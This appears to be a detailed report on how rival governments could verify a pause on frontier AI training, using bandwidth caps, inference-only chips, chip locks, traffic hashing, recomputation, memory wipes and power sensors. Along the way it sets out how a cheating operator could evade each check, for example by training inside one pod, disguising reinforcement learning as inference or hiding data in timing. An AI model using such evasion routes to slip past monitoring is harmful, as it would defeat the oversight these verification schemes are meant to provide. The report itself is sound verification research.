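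The 350-fold figure also applies only to models far too large for one pod. For a model twice the size of today's largest, the penalty from routing would be smaller. A model like Llama 3.1 405B would fit in one pod even during training, so developers could train a copy in each pod and combine the copies occasionally. Scher and Thiergart estimate 13.1 MB/s for such a run, about a tenth of Lucid Computing's cap. The company says the cap and router would still prevent efficient training across several pods, but gives no figure for models of this size.

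### Why the caps differ so much

| Proposal | Chips per pod or node | Cap in each direction | Cap per chip | Traffic it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 kB/s | 1 kB/s | Text at 2024 speeds |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1 MB/s | 500 kB/s | Text, images and video at low volume |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s | Image-heavy requests at full load |

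Lucid Computing's cap is 125 times as high as the one in the experiment, but only about 3.5 times as high per chip, because its pod is larger. If the image traffic in the experiment grew in proportion to the number of chips, it would reach about 25 MB/s for a 72-chip pod, so a cap of 1 MB/s would block a service that the agreement was meant to allow.

The rest is an allowance for busy periods and large inputs. Lucid Computing estimates that a pod would receive at most 5–6 MB/s when it handles only text, including encryption and formatting overhead. If customers send many images for analysis, the figure rises to 30–60 MB/s. The company then at least doubles that figure so customers and operators should not notice the cap.

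This allowance weakens the restriction on training, because the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap. If a pod handled only text, a cap of 12.5 MB/s would still be twice what it needed and would make the estimated slowdown ten times greater. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and supervising more closely those that handle larger data. That seems better than giving every pod a cap high enough for images, although the operator would have less freedom to move work between pods.

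### What operators would pay

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company could install the software from the July experiment with a couple of person-weeks of work and no new equipment. Governments that distrust each other would need a much more secure system, with separate devices, enclosures, cameras and inspectors. None of the proposals gives a full cost for such a system.

Cankaya's cost estimates for network taps, which copy or record traffic instead of limiting it, offer a rough comparison. Taps where a data centre connects to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of its total price, and taps on its internal network about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the external connections and $20–150 million for the internal network. A device that only limits traffic might cost less, since it does not have to process or store the traffic.

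Changes to how the operator works could cost more than the equipment. In Lucid Computing's design, the pods can only answer inference requests. When a model needs to search the web or run code, a machine outside the pod has to do it and return the result as a new request. The company thinks that, for ordinary text services, developers could handle this with modest changes to their software. Engineers would find it harder to debug programs, install new packages or use experimental code on the pods.

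Random routing increases the computing each conversation needs. Normally a provider can send a customer's next message to the same machine, which still has the earlier part of the conversation in memory. Under the design, the message goes to a random pod, so the provider has to resend the whole conversation and the pod has to reprocess it. The increase would probably be largest for AI agents, because they return to the model after every search or piece of code. The company says it needs to do more research on how much this would slow inference.

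### Prototypes since the first proposals

Amodo, which builds verification prototypes, has tested a traffic limiter that does not rely on ordinary server software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it used network cards with their own processors to cap the traffic of individual trays, the drawers that hold chips in a rack. Amodo is also working on equipment that records traffic. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a device that would sit behind a network tap and compute a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through. The limiter makes it more plausible that engineers could add caps to existing servers, but it does not show that the caps would hold if the operator tried to get around them.

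Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which some teams will build verification systems and others will try to break them. The first system includes a traffic shaper, randomised routing, and hardware that checks each server's identity and software. The company cites an assessment by Amodo that ranks this kind of adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. Cankaya has called for the first pilot project to demonstrate an inference-only retrofit, which would also test how well the parts work together in an operating data centre.

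### Reinforcement learning and small models

A cap on traffic works best against pre-training. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, which pods can do separately while sending out only text. Adjusting the weights takes much less computing, so a developer could do it inside one pod or on hidden compute elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the mechanism may not be effective against reinforcement learning, and they did not test it.

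Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that if developers came to spend most of their training budget on generating high-quality training data, most of the work would pass as permitted inference. This is the most serious objection to bandwidth limits, because a developer could use such training to improve existing models during a pause.

The retrofit would still hinder reinforcement learning. The pods need updated weights as the model learns, and the checked channel should block any model that the verifier has not approved. Sending all the weights of a 671-billion-weight model through the ordinary connection would take about 15 days at 1 MB/s, but only three hours under Lucid Computing's cap. Developers can also send less by training only a small fraction of the weights. The check on incoming weights may therefore matter more than the cap against reinforcement learning, and it would have to cover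 partial updates as well as whole models.

A cap also does not affect training that stays inside one pod. Under Lucid Computing's assumptions about chip speed, a single pod could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a possible ceiling mentioned by Al Ramiah and colleagues, in about 13 months. A developer could finish much smaller runs far sooner, running a different experiment in each pod, and use the results to improve its methods. It could also fine-tune an existing model. Smaller pods would slow all of this, but would also make inference on large models less efficient.

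Lucid Computing does not claim to prevent training within a pod. It presents traffic shaping as a first phase, to be followed by recomputation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses recomputation, together with memory wiping and an accounting of what the chips have done.

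## Could new chips run AI models but not train them?

A bandwidth cap has two weaknesses: every chip can still train a small model, and a government that abandons the agreement can remove the cap. Chips that are useless for training would avoid both. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Several companies already sell chips specialised for inference, and one start-up has built a small model permanently into silicon. For the plan to work, chips would have to run much larger models, and designers would have to deliberately make those chips bad at training.

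### The hardwired pause

Two of the researchers, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, described the plan to Nautilus as a template that governments could adapt. Governments would first halt production of training-capable chips, the general-purpose kind that Nvidia makes. Factories would then produce inference-only chips, which might accept only models that had passed a safety standard. As the new chips reached data centres, operators would retire the older ones so that nobody could use them to restart the AI race. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen described the same sequence in an article for Mint.

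The older chips would stay in service for years. Fithian says governments would have to register the vast majority of them and verify either that they were not being used for training or that their configuration made training difficult. The tools for this, he says, are still in development. A hardwired pause would therefore rely on something like the inference-only retrofit until enough new chips existed.

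Another co-author, Krueger (2026), writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that the plan would work "without trusting China". It would still need China's consent. Holliday told Nautilus that the team studied only the case in which both governments want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing too.

### What training needs from a chip

During inference, a chip multiplies the incoming numbers by the model's weights, one layer after another, until it produces a token. Training starts with the same calculation and then works backwards through the layers. At each layer, the chip multiplies the error by the weights to pass it back to the previous layer. It also multiplies the error by the intermediate results it saved earlier to calculate how much each weight should change. Finally, it writes the new weights into memory.

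Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires. Matrix multiplication would have to stay, because it makes up most of the work in both training and inference, but designers could remove the ability to overwrite weights or fix the order in which the chip performs its operations. Scher and Thiergart think some existing inference chips may already be of little use for training because their order of operations is inflexible.

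Training also takes more memory than inference. The chip has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass uses them, along with a correction for every weight and usually running averages of past corrections. Lucid Computing estimated that all this takes 8 bytes per weight. Running a finished model with four-bit weights takes half a byte per weight, plus space for the conversations in progress.

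The number format matters because training changes weights by very small amounts. A four-bit number can take only 16 values. That is often precise enough for a finished weight, but a change much smaller than the gap between two values would be lost to rounding. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights while they train. A chip limited to four-bit arithmetic could still update that copy, but slowly, because software would have to combine several imprecise operations to imitate each precise one.

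Large training runs also need fast connections between chips so that they can share results after every step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A manufacturer could leave out the circuits for those connections, which would be harder to reverse than a cap on a cable. But some inference chips need fast connections too. Groq's chips keep a model's weights in fast on-chip memory. That memory is too small for a large model, so operators spread the model over a rack of chips.

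Only one of inference's two phases, generating text one token at a time, is easy to separate from training. During this phase, a general-purpose chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Yuan and Long (2026) estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that it uses a single-digit percentage of its arithmetic capacity. A chip built only for this phase could have far less arithmetic capacity, which would make it poor at training.

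But a model has to read the prompt before it can generate an answer. The chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units fully busy, much as in the forward half of training. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia unveiled a rack in March 2026 that uses its general-purpose chips to read prompts and Groq's chips to generate answers. AMD and Cerebras announced a similar division of work in July. So the most specialised inference systems on the market still contain chips that can train models. To replace those chips, designers would need one that reads long prompts quickly but cannot run the backward calculation at a useful speed.

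### A model built into silicon

The Toronto start-up Taalas has gone furthest in this direction. Its HC1 chip can run only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary chip keeps a model's weights in memory and repeatedly moves them to its arithmetic units. For the HC1, the factory builds the weights into the transistors. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, a single transistor stores four bits and performs the multiplication that uses them. A smaller, rewritable memory holds the current conversation and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

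AI Central compares the speed of three chips running this model:

| Chip | Where the weights are | Tokens per second for one user | Can it train models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Separate memory beside the processor | About 230 | Yes |
| Cerebras wafer-sized chip | Rewritable memory on the chip | About 1,900 | Yes |
| Taalas HC1 | Fixed in the transistors | About 17,000 | It cannot change its built-in weights |

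The H200 figure is calculated from Taalas's claim that the HC1 is 74 times as fast. The HC1's speed is also the company's own figure, and AI Central knew of no published independent test. The HC1 card draws about 200 watts, and ten fit in an ordinary air-cooled server.

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, while Lucid Computing estimates that a current frontier model has 6 trillion. At the HC1's density, one copy of such a model would take 750 chips (6 trillion ÷ 8 billion). Each chip would hold a different part of the model, so the factory would have to produce 750 different patterns of weights. A newer manufacturing process would reduce the number of chips, but the HC1 is weak evidence that anyone could build a frontier model into chips this way at a reasonable cost.

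*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutes and the chip company Cambricon, proposes another processor with a model's weights built in. If the United States and China could both make such chips, neither would have to buy them from the other.

### The cost of being tied to one model

Correcting or replacing a built-in model requires making a new chip, according to *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. The article calls the approach unsuitable for cloud services and best for narrow tasks that rarely change, such as in industrial equipment. At present a frontier model may be out of date within months, so a chip that can run only that model soon loses its value.

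Eichengreen and his co-authors reply in Mint that a pause would remove this disadvantage, because no new frontier models would replace the old ones. Their argument is sound if investors expect the pause to last. A company that paid for 750 chip patterns would lose much of its investment if governments allowed training again two years later. Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

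Building a model into a chip would also make safety problems harder to fix. If researchers found a dangerous ability or a security flaw in the model, its developer could not replace the weights with corrected ones. Operators could filter the model's inputs and outputs or load an adapter, but they might have to scrap the chips if the fault were serious.

A programmable inference-only chip would be more practical. It could load any model with a valid digital signature from the approving authority, so operators could install a corrected version the same day. But someone who broke or stole the signing key could also load unapproved models.

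### Could someone train on them anyway?

Chips sold for inference can sometimes be used for training. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 demonstration of this with Amazon's Inferentia. They think developers could repurpose some other inference chips without much effort, and that future ones would have to be deliberately inefficient at training to reassure a rival. They rated designing such chips as moderately feasible and estimated that it would take one to four years.

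Limits on training chips can miss hardware that still helps improve models, as Nvidia's H20 shows. The United States had restricted exports of chips suited to training frontier models, but the H20, which was strong at inference, remained available to Chinese buyers, according to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*. According to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, inference has become central to training and fine-tuning, so even a chip that could never update a model's weights might perform much of the computation needed to improve it.

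Chips like the HC1 would hinder reinforcement learning more than a bandwidth cap does. Reinforcement learning works best when the scored attempts come from the latest version of the model, but the model built into an HC1 never changes, so its attempts would become less useful as the version in training diverged from it. Developers could partly get around this by training adapters on a few hidden chips and loading the adapters into the HC1's rewritable memory. A manufacturer could leave out that memory or require signed adapters, but operators would then lose a quick way to fix faults.

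Holliday says the new chips would make it infeasible for AI to improve itself by training new models, whether a person or an earlier model ran the training. They would not stop AI from finding better training methods for later use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, in the longer term, the line between training and inference may become unreliable as models gain more from extra computing at inference and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. A ban on training would achieve less as existing models got better at using inference.

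### Why stop making training-capable chips?

Governments could let factories keep making chips but control where they go. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which only monitored data centres receive new chips and inference on existing systems stays legal. Hospitals and universities could still use general-purpose chips inside those centres, and nobody would need to invent a new kind of chip.

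The objection is that the stock of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing grows during a pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even when everyone else complies. If the number of chips quadruples and a cheating state diverts the same small share as before, it could finish the same training run in roughly a quarter of the time. A production halt would remove this source of growth and leave inspectors with a stock that only shrinks.

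Such a halt is enforceable mainly because so few companies can make the equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors. One machine costs about $400 million and fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI Breakout Time* notes that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. Factories could still make phone chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that phone chips differ enough from AI chips for inspectors to confirm that a factory makes only phone chips.

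### Could the pause last a decade?

Fithian and Holliday envisage a pause of about ten years, or "a decade or more", as they write in Mint. Their argument depends on how large frontier training runs are. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. To go well beyond such a model, a cheating state would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while convincing everyone that they were still serving customers. Krueger says more than 99.9% of existing chips could be found and governed.

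The estimate depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, as the paper acknowledges. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. The paper also says the pause could fail if the initial census missed too many chips, factory monitoring was weak, or leaders in either country lost patience.

Replacing the old chips would take much of a decade. Suppose inference-only chips take three years to reach mass production, and operators then replace a fifth of the old stock each year. The last training-capable chips would leave service eight years after the halt began. For most of that time, the pause would depend on monitoring the old chips, and inspectors would also have to confirm that operators destroyed retired chips rather than storing them.

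During the first three years, nobody would add AI chips of either kind. Companies could move their training chips to inference and run their models more efficiently, but a shortage would become more likely as demand grew. To avoid one, governments might delay the production halt until inference-only chips were ready, though they would then have more chips to monitor.

The halt would also affect people who have no interest in frontier models. Scientists use the same chips for simulations, and companies use them to train small models for medical scans or factory inspection. Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would let some of this research continue, though they would suit a university better than a company with trade secrets. They would also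 need close inspection, because their chips would be the most useful ones to anyone who wanted to cheat.

### China's own chips

ASML's monopoly gives other governments less control over China, because it already makes AI chips with older equipment. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025, thought Huawei had probably stalled at 7-nanometre manufacturing. On paper, Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performed slightly worse than Nvidia's H100, and McGuire suspected the real gap was larger.

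The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a change in US policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, which implies an expected output of less than 500,000. Even a fraction of that output would be significant compared with the 100,000 chips that Fithian mentions for Astra, although Chinese chips are weaker than the ones OpenAI uses. A production halt would have to include inspections of Chinese factories.

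Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still imports other components. He thinks that if Beijing refused to join a pause and openly expanded its production, other countries could slow it down a great deal but would find it much harder to impose a pause. He also thinks a secret supply chain would be very hard to hide from intelligence agencies looking for one.

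Announcing a production halt in advance would also give companies in both countries a reason to stockpile. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei stockpiled chip components, including high-bandwidth memory, before US export controls took effect, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than three million advanced dies, the silicon pieces inside chips, for Chinese AI efforts. A halt would therefore need to start soon after its announcement and cover unfinished chips and memory as well as completed processors.

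### Locks on general-purpose chips

Governments could build controls into general-purpose chips instead of replacing them. The simplest control is a remote shut-off, which stops a chip on command. Engineers could add one to some existing chips by changing their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware, but an attacker with physical access might defeat it by exploiting a single weak point. A more secure design would place thousands of small security blocks throughout a new chip, each able to stop essential operations unless it received authorisation.

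A chip with an expiring licence runs for a set time or a set number of operations, then stops unless it receives a new signed licence. A thief who disconnects the chip from the internet can avoid a shut-off command but cannot renew the licence. Neither the command nor the licence distinguishes training from inference, so a government that used either to stop training would also cut off customers using models on those chips, unless another mechanism checked what each chip was doing.

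Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to provide that check. A secure processor beside each AI chip would examine the chip's computations and block any that broke the rules, and an enclosure around both would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. The parties could update the rules together, for example to lower a limit on training. These guarantees are the most versatile of the controls and the most complicated to build. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues found no working prototypes of monitoring built into chips, and the multi-block shut-off is also still a proposal.

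Products and bills that sound similar mostly have other purposes. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, which helps customers monitor and quarantine AI agents that leave their boundaries. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them, but would not require changes to chips.

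A rival would have good reason to distrust a lock that the other side designed. Whoever held the keys could shut down the rival's data centres during a crisis, including those serving hospitals or the armed forces. Even if the two governments shared the keys, inspectors would struggle to prove that a chip with billions of transistors had no second, hidden switch. A criminal group or a hostile AI system might also steal the keys. If the chip's owner broke the lock, it would again have a fully capable training chip.

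A chip with a built-in model avoids most of these problems because it needs no key to prevent training. Each country could make its own chips, and inspectors could cut open random samples and compare the circuits with an agreed design. A programmable chip that runs only approved models would again require trust, since the United States and China would have to decide who signs the approvals.

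## How could a rival state check what the chips are computing?

If the two governments agreed to stop training, each would want proof that the other was using its chips only for inference. The party supplying the proof, called the prover, controls the chips, the software and the building, so the verifier has little reason to believe its reports. The most direct evidence would be the prover's model weights or its customers' conversations, but the prover will not hand these over. Bandwidth limits avoid the need for this evidence, but they do little to prevent reinforcement learning or training inside one pod.

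Cryptography offers a partial solution. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. The most detailed plan for applying this to AI data centres is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts could find its mistakes.

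The draft assumes that the prover is a government working with all its companies to hide forbidden work, and that the verifier is a government that would steal the weights if it could. It also assumes that a cheating government wants to stay in the agreement and avoid being caught. Such a government has to escape detection every time, so checking a small random sample may be enough to deter it.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

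Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot that runs on a pod of perhaps a few hundred chips. Every connection between the pod and the outside world passes through a network tap, which copies everything sent in or out, including the question, the answer, file transfers and maintenance traffic, without interpreting it.

The tap then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each group of data packets. The same data always produce the same hash, but in practice nobody can recover the data from the hash or find different data that produce the same hash. Only the hashes leave the building. The prover and the verifier receive them at almost the same moment, and each records the time. The prover keeps the full traffic and a list of what each hash covers.

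*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a small example. Each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. If the model writes a 120-token answer and then a 70-token one, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier asks about the first hash months later, the prover has to produce exactly those 150 packets, because changing a single word would change the hash.

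The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed group of computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover supplies the traffic for those hashes and the technical details of the original run. The sealed computers check that the traffic matches the hashes, run the declared model again on the same question, and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also check that the model is on the approved list. If everything matches, they release little more than a pass and the hashes they checked, while the question, the answer and the weights stay in the data centre.

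The prover fails outright if it cannot produce the matching traffic. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, or the sealed computers disagree among themselves, the parties have to investigate, because a mismatch may mean cheating but can also come from a software error or a faulty chip. The verifier can't treat every fault as a violation without the agreement soon collapsing, but the checks would deter nobody if it accepted every excuse. The draft calls for an agreed procedure that reveals more and more detail until the parties can identify the cause, but leaves negotiators to decide what the procedure contains.

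### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

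The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one to detect the same false share. But that share represents more hidden work in a large data centre. In the draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so a false share of 0.1% would be about 17 million requests a day. The parties would therefore have to decide how much hidden work matters before they chose a sample size.

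The prover has to store the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the amount for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes per token including formatting:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s

This comes to about 1,260 petabytes a year. Enough 28-terabyte drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million at €500 each, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues consider this an upper bound, because the prover could compress the data or leave out the formatting.

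A verifier could work out very short messages by hashing large numbers of likely phrases and looking for matches, so each hash should cover at least ten tokens or so.

### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is most useful if the second run exactly reproduces the first. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. That order can depend on how many requests a chip is processing together, so two runs of the same model on the same question can differ slightly. If the verifier tolerates such differences, part of the output remains unexplained and could carry information that the declared model did not produce. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this part at about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 busy chips, it adds up to 40 megabits per second, by far the largest gap they expect to remain in their design.

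It may be possible to close this gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia chips and found that most differences between results were not random. Results matched to the last bit when the chip type, the software, the weights, the way the model was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together were all the same. Of these, only the number of requests changes during normal operation, so the operator would have to record only that one extra number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

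Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers, so a verifier would not need the same chips as the prover. The program reproduced every bit of the intermediate results of Qwen 3 4B, a small Chinese model. Most tests covered single parts of the model, though one covered a complete pass through it.

This would make recomputation a pass-or-fail test. But the program is slow, the model has only 4 billion weights, and China's own chips would each need a similar program. Cankaya is also the lead author of the tap design and the system overview, so the results still need independent confirmation.

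### Checking without a chip both sides trust

A single trusted computer could do all this much more simply, but nobody knows how to make one that both governments would accept. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its transistors, without adding a component or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

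*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which each side relies only on its own computers. The two sides share simple optical parts that inspectors can examine under a microscope. The most important is a splitter, which divides the light in a glass fibre into two identical signals. The verifier supplies the device that computes hashes of the traffic, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends out. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the device has sent nothing else out of the building.

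The verifier's device might still hide a message in the timing or shape of the light pulses. To prevent this, the prover receives the signal and sends it on in a standard form. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover passed on the hashes unchanged.

Some parts of ordinary network traffic have to be random, and a party that chose them could use them to carry a message. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose a coin flip between machines. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side can control the result.

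The sealed facility contains at least three computers: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same data and release a verdict only if they agree. Secure computers are too simple to run a frontier model quickly, so each one sends the heavy calculation to an ordinary AI chip. It gives the chip the recorded question but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't simply copy it. One computer could still be rigged to disagree and block a verdict, and each such fault could reveal one bit of information, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of faults.

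As with bandwidth caps, all of this fails if a pod has another way to communicate, so the plan also needs guards, sensors and cable inspections.

### What is in the memory?

A tap records only what enters and leaves the pod, so it reveals little about undeclared work that stays inside. Memory checks are meant to prevent such work by filling the memory it would need. The verifier has the chips fill their memory with random-looking data that take a long time to generate, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. A chip that has replaced the data with something else will answer more slowly than one that has kept them, because it has to generate them again or fetch them from elsewhere.

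Almost all the memory has to be full, because a useful model can be small. Suppose a pod has 100 chips with 192 GB each, and the verifier wants to rule out an undeclared model of 1 GB:

1 GB ÷ (100 × 192 GB) ≈ 0.005%

The random data must therefore take up more than 99.99% of the memory. By the sampling formula, the verifier would have to test about 58,000 random locations for a 95% chance of detecting that 1 GB was missing. A computer can do this easily. Making sure the verifier knows about all the memory is harder, since some of it may be reserved for the chip's low-level software.

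*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar test for a single chip. The chip hashes data from its own fast memory measurably sooner than data from outside, and it can do other work during the test. Across a network, the difference is also large in theory, since accessing a server's own memory takes roughly 0.1–0.2 microseconds and accessing another server's takes roughly 1–2 microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet used this difference to tell two servers apart.

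While a pod is serving customers, the declared model and its conversations take up much of the memory. The verifier would have to estimate how much by rerunning sampled requests, then require the rest to be filled with random data. Any error in the estimate would leave some room for other work, and the error would probably be much larger than 0.005%.

### Wiping the memory

If the random data fill the whole memory, they also erase whatever was there before. Verifiers could use this to wipe a pod periodically. The operator would then reload the approved model through a fast, checked channel.

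Disks make a full wipe slow. Amodo experimented with Nvidia's H200 chips, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a full wipe would take about 24 hours on a system built around the newer GB200. Without the disks, the estimate falls to 43 minutes for one tray of chips. An operator that wiped its pods this way once a day would lose about 3% of its computing time, plus the time to reload the model. Verifiers would also have to disconnect the disks or check them in some other way.

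### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility. The prover's own computers would produce a mathematical proof that a certain model turned a certain input into a certain output. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or any other private data, so its equipment would never handle them.

Producing such proofs takes far longer than inference. Using the zkLLM system, one A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also describe delays of hundreds of seconds in existing systems, and propose lighter checks based on sampling. Specialised hardware may help, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, still describe generating proofs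 as computationally demanding. They found that the main bottleneck depends on the proof system and the length of the input, so speeding up one operation may not help much overall.

The delay matters less if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. At 803 seconds per proof, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that each proof for a model 100 times as large would take ten times as long, or more than two hours on one chip, assuming that a trend measured on small models continues.

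Zero-knowledge proofs have other problems besides speed. They use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so nobody can yet prove the exact output of a large model as a chip computed it. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan, to use if they mature.

### Three thresholds for reinforcement learning

A check must be very precise to distinguish inference used in reinforcement learning from inference that serves customers. According to an analysis from early 2026, simpler measures would barely slow training, but any one of three stronger measures would probably make it impractical with current methods.

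| Measure | Threshold | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for what the chips compute or hold in memory | More than 95% | No robust demonstration by early 2026 |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes per wipe, without disks |
| Output that recomputation cannot explain | Less than 0.01% | About 1% in early 2026; exact matches in small tests in June |

The 95% threshold is based on the assumption that a government might already have about 5% of its computing in secret data centres. If no more than another 5% were unaccounted for in monitored data centres, a cheating government would gain little from using it. The threshold would have to be higher if the parties believed they could find almost all hidden chips.

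Frequent wipes are meant to erase an undeclared model before it finishes loading. At 100 kB/s, a 3 GB model takes more than eight hours to load. At Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 125 MB/s, it would take 24 seconds, so wipes would also require either a much lower cap or a reliable check on incoming data.

The analysis took about a week of work and found no prototype that reached any of the thresholds. In a later, more hopeful note, the author thought that developing the measures on short notice was feasible, that memory checks and recomputation were probably workable, and that prototypes of some measures would probably appear within months.

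Cankaya's June results support the note on recomputation. But in a working data centre, the verifier would also have to explain everything else that leaves a pod, such as logs and error messages, and Cankaya lists this as an open question. The evidence for wipes is much weaker, since even the estimate of 43 minutes is about ten times too long.

The author expected developers to need at least a year to adapt their training methods to any of the three measures, if they could do so at all. That estimate does not hold if AI is already speeding up AI research. A government that wanted to rely on these checks would have reason to install them early.

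### Six layers of verification

Taps and recomputation are only part of a broader scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers. The first is security features inside the chips. Two more use separate devices, with network taps in one and sensors that measure things like power use in the other. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

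Each complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it does not cover small training runs.

The tap layer that Baker and colleagues describe intercepts data passing between chips, and its strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Cankaya's system records only the connection between the pod and the outside world. This makes it cheaper and easier to add to existing data centres, but it also means the system needs memory checks or some other way to account for work inside the pod.

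Sensor-based verification has advanced since 2025. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of an H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model. Software that had learned only these permitted patterns then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If training took place during that recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor regularly with known training, though this would not expose every bad recording.

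Sensors for a whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect some kinds of training hidden in declared inference, usually within a day. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that using power to account for all the computing is harder, because the energy per operation depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling. These results suggest that power sensors would work better as an alarm than as a way to reach the 95% threshold.

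### How long would deployment take?

Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people are closest to ready because they need little new technology. They expect that the party being checked could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. When their paper appeared, developers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the components.

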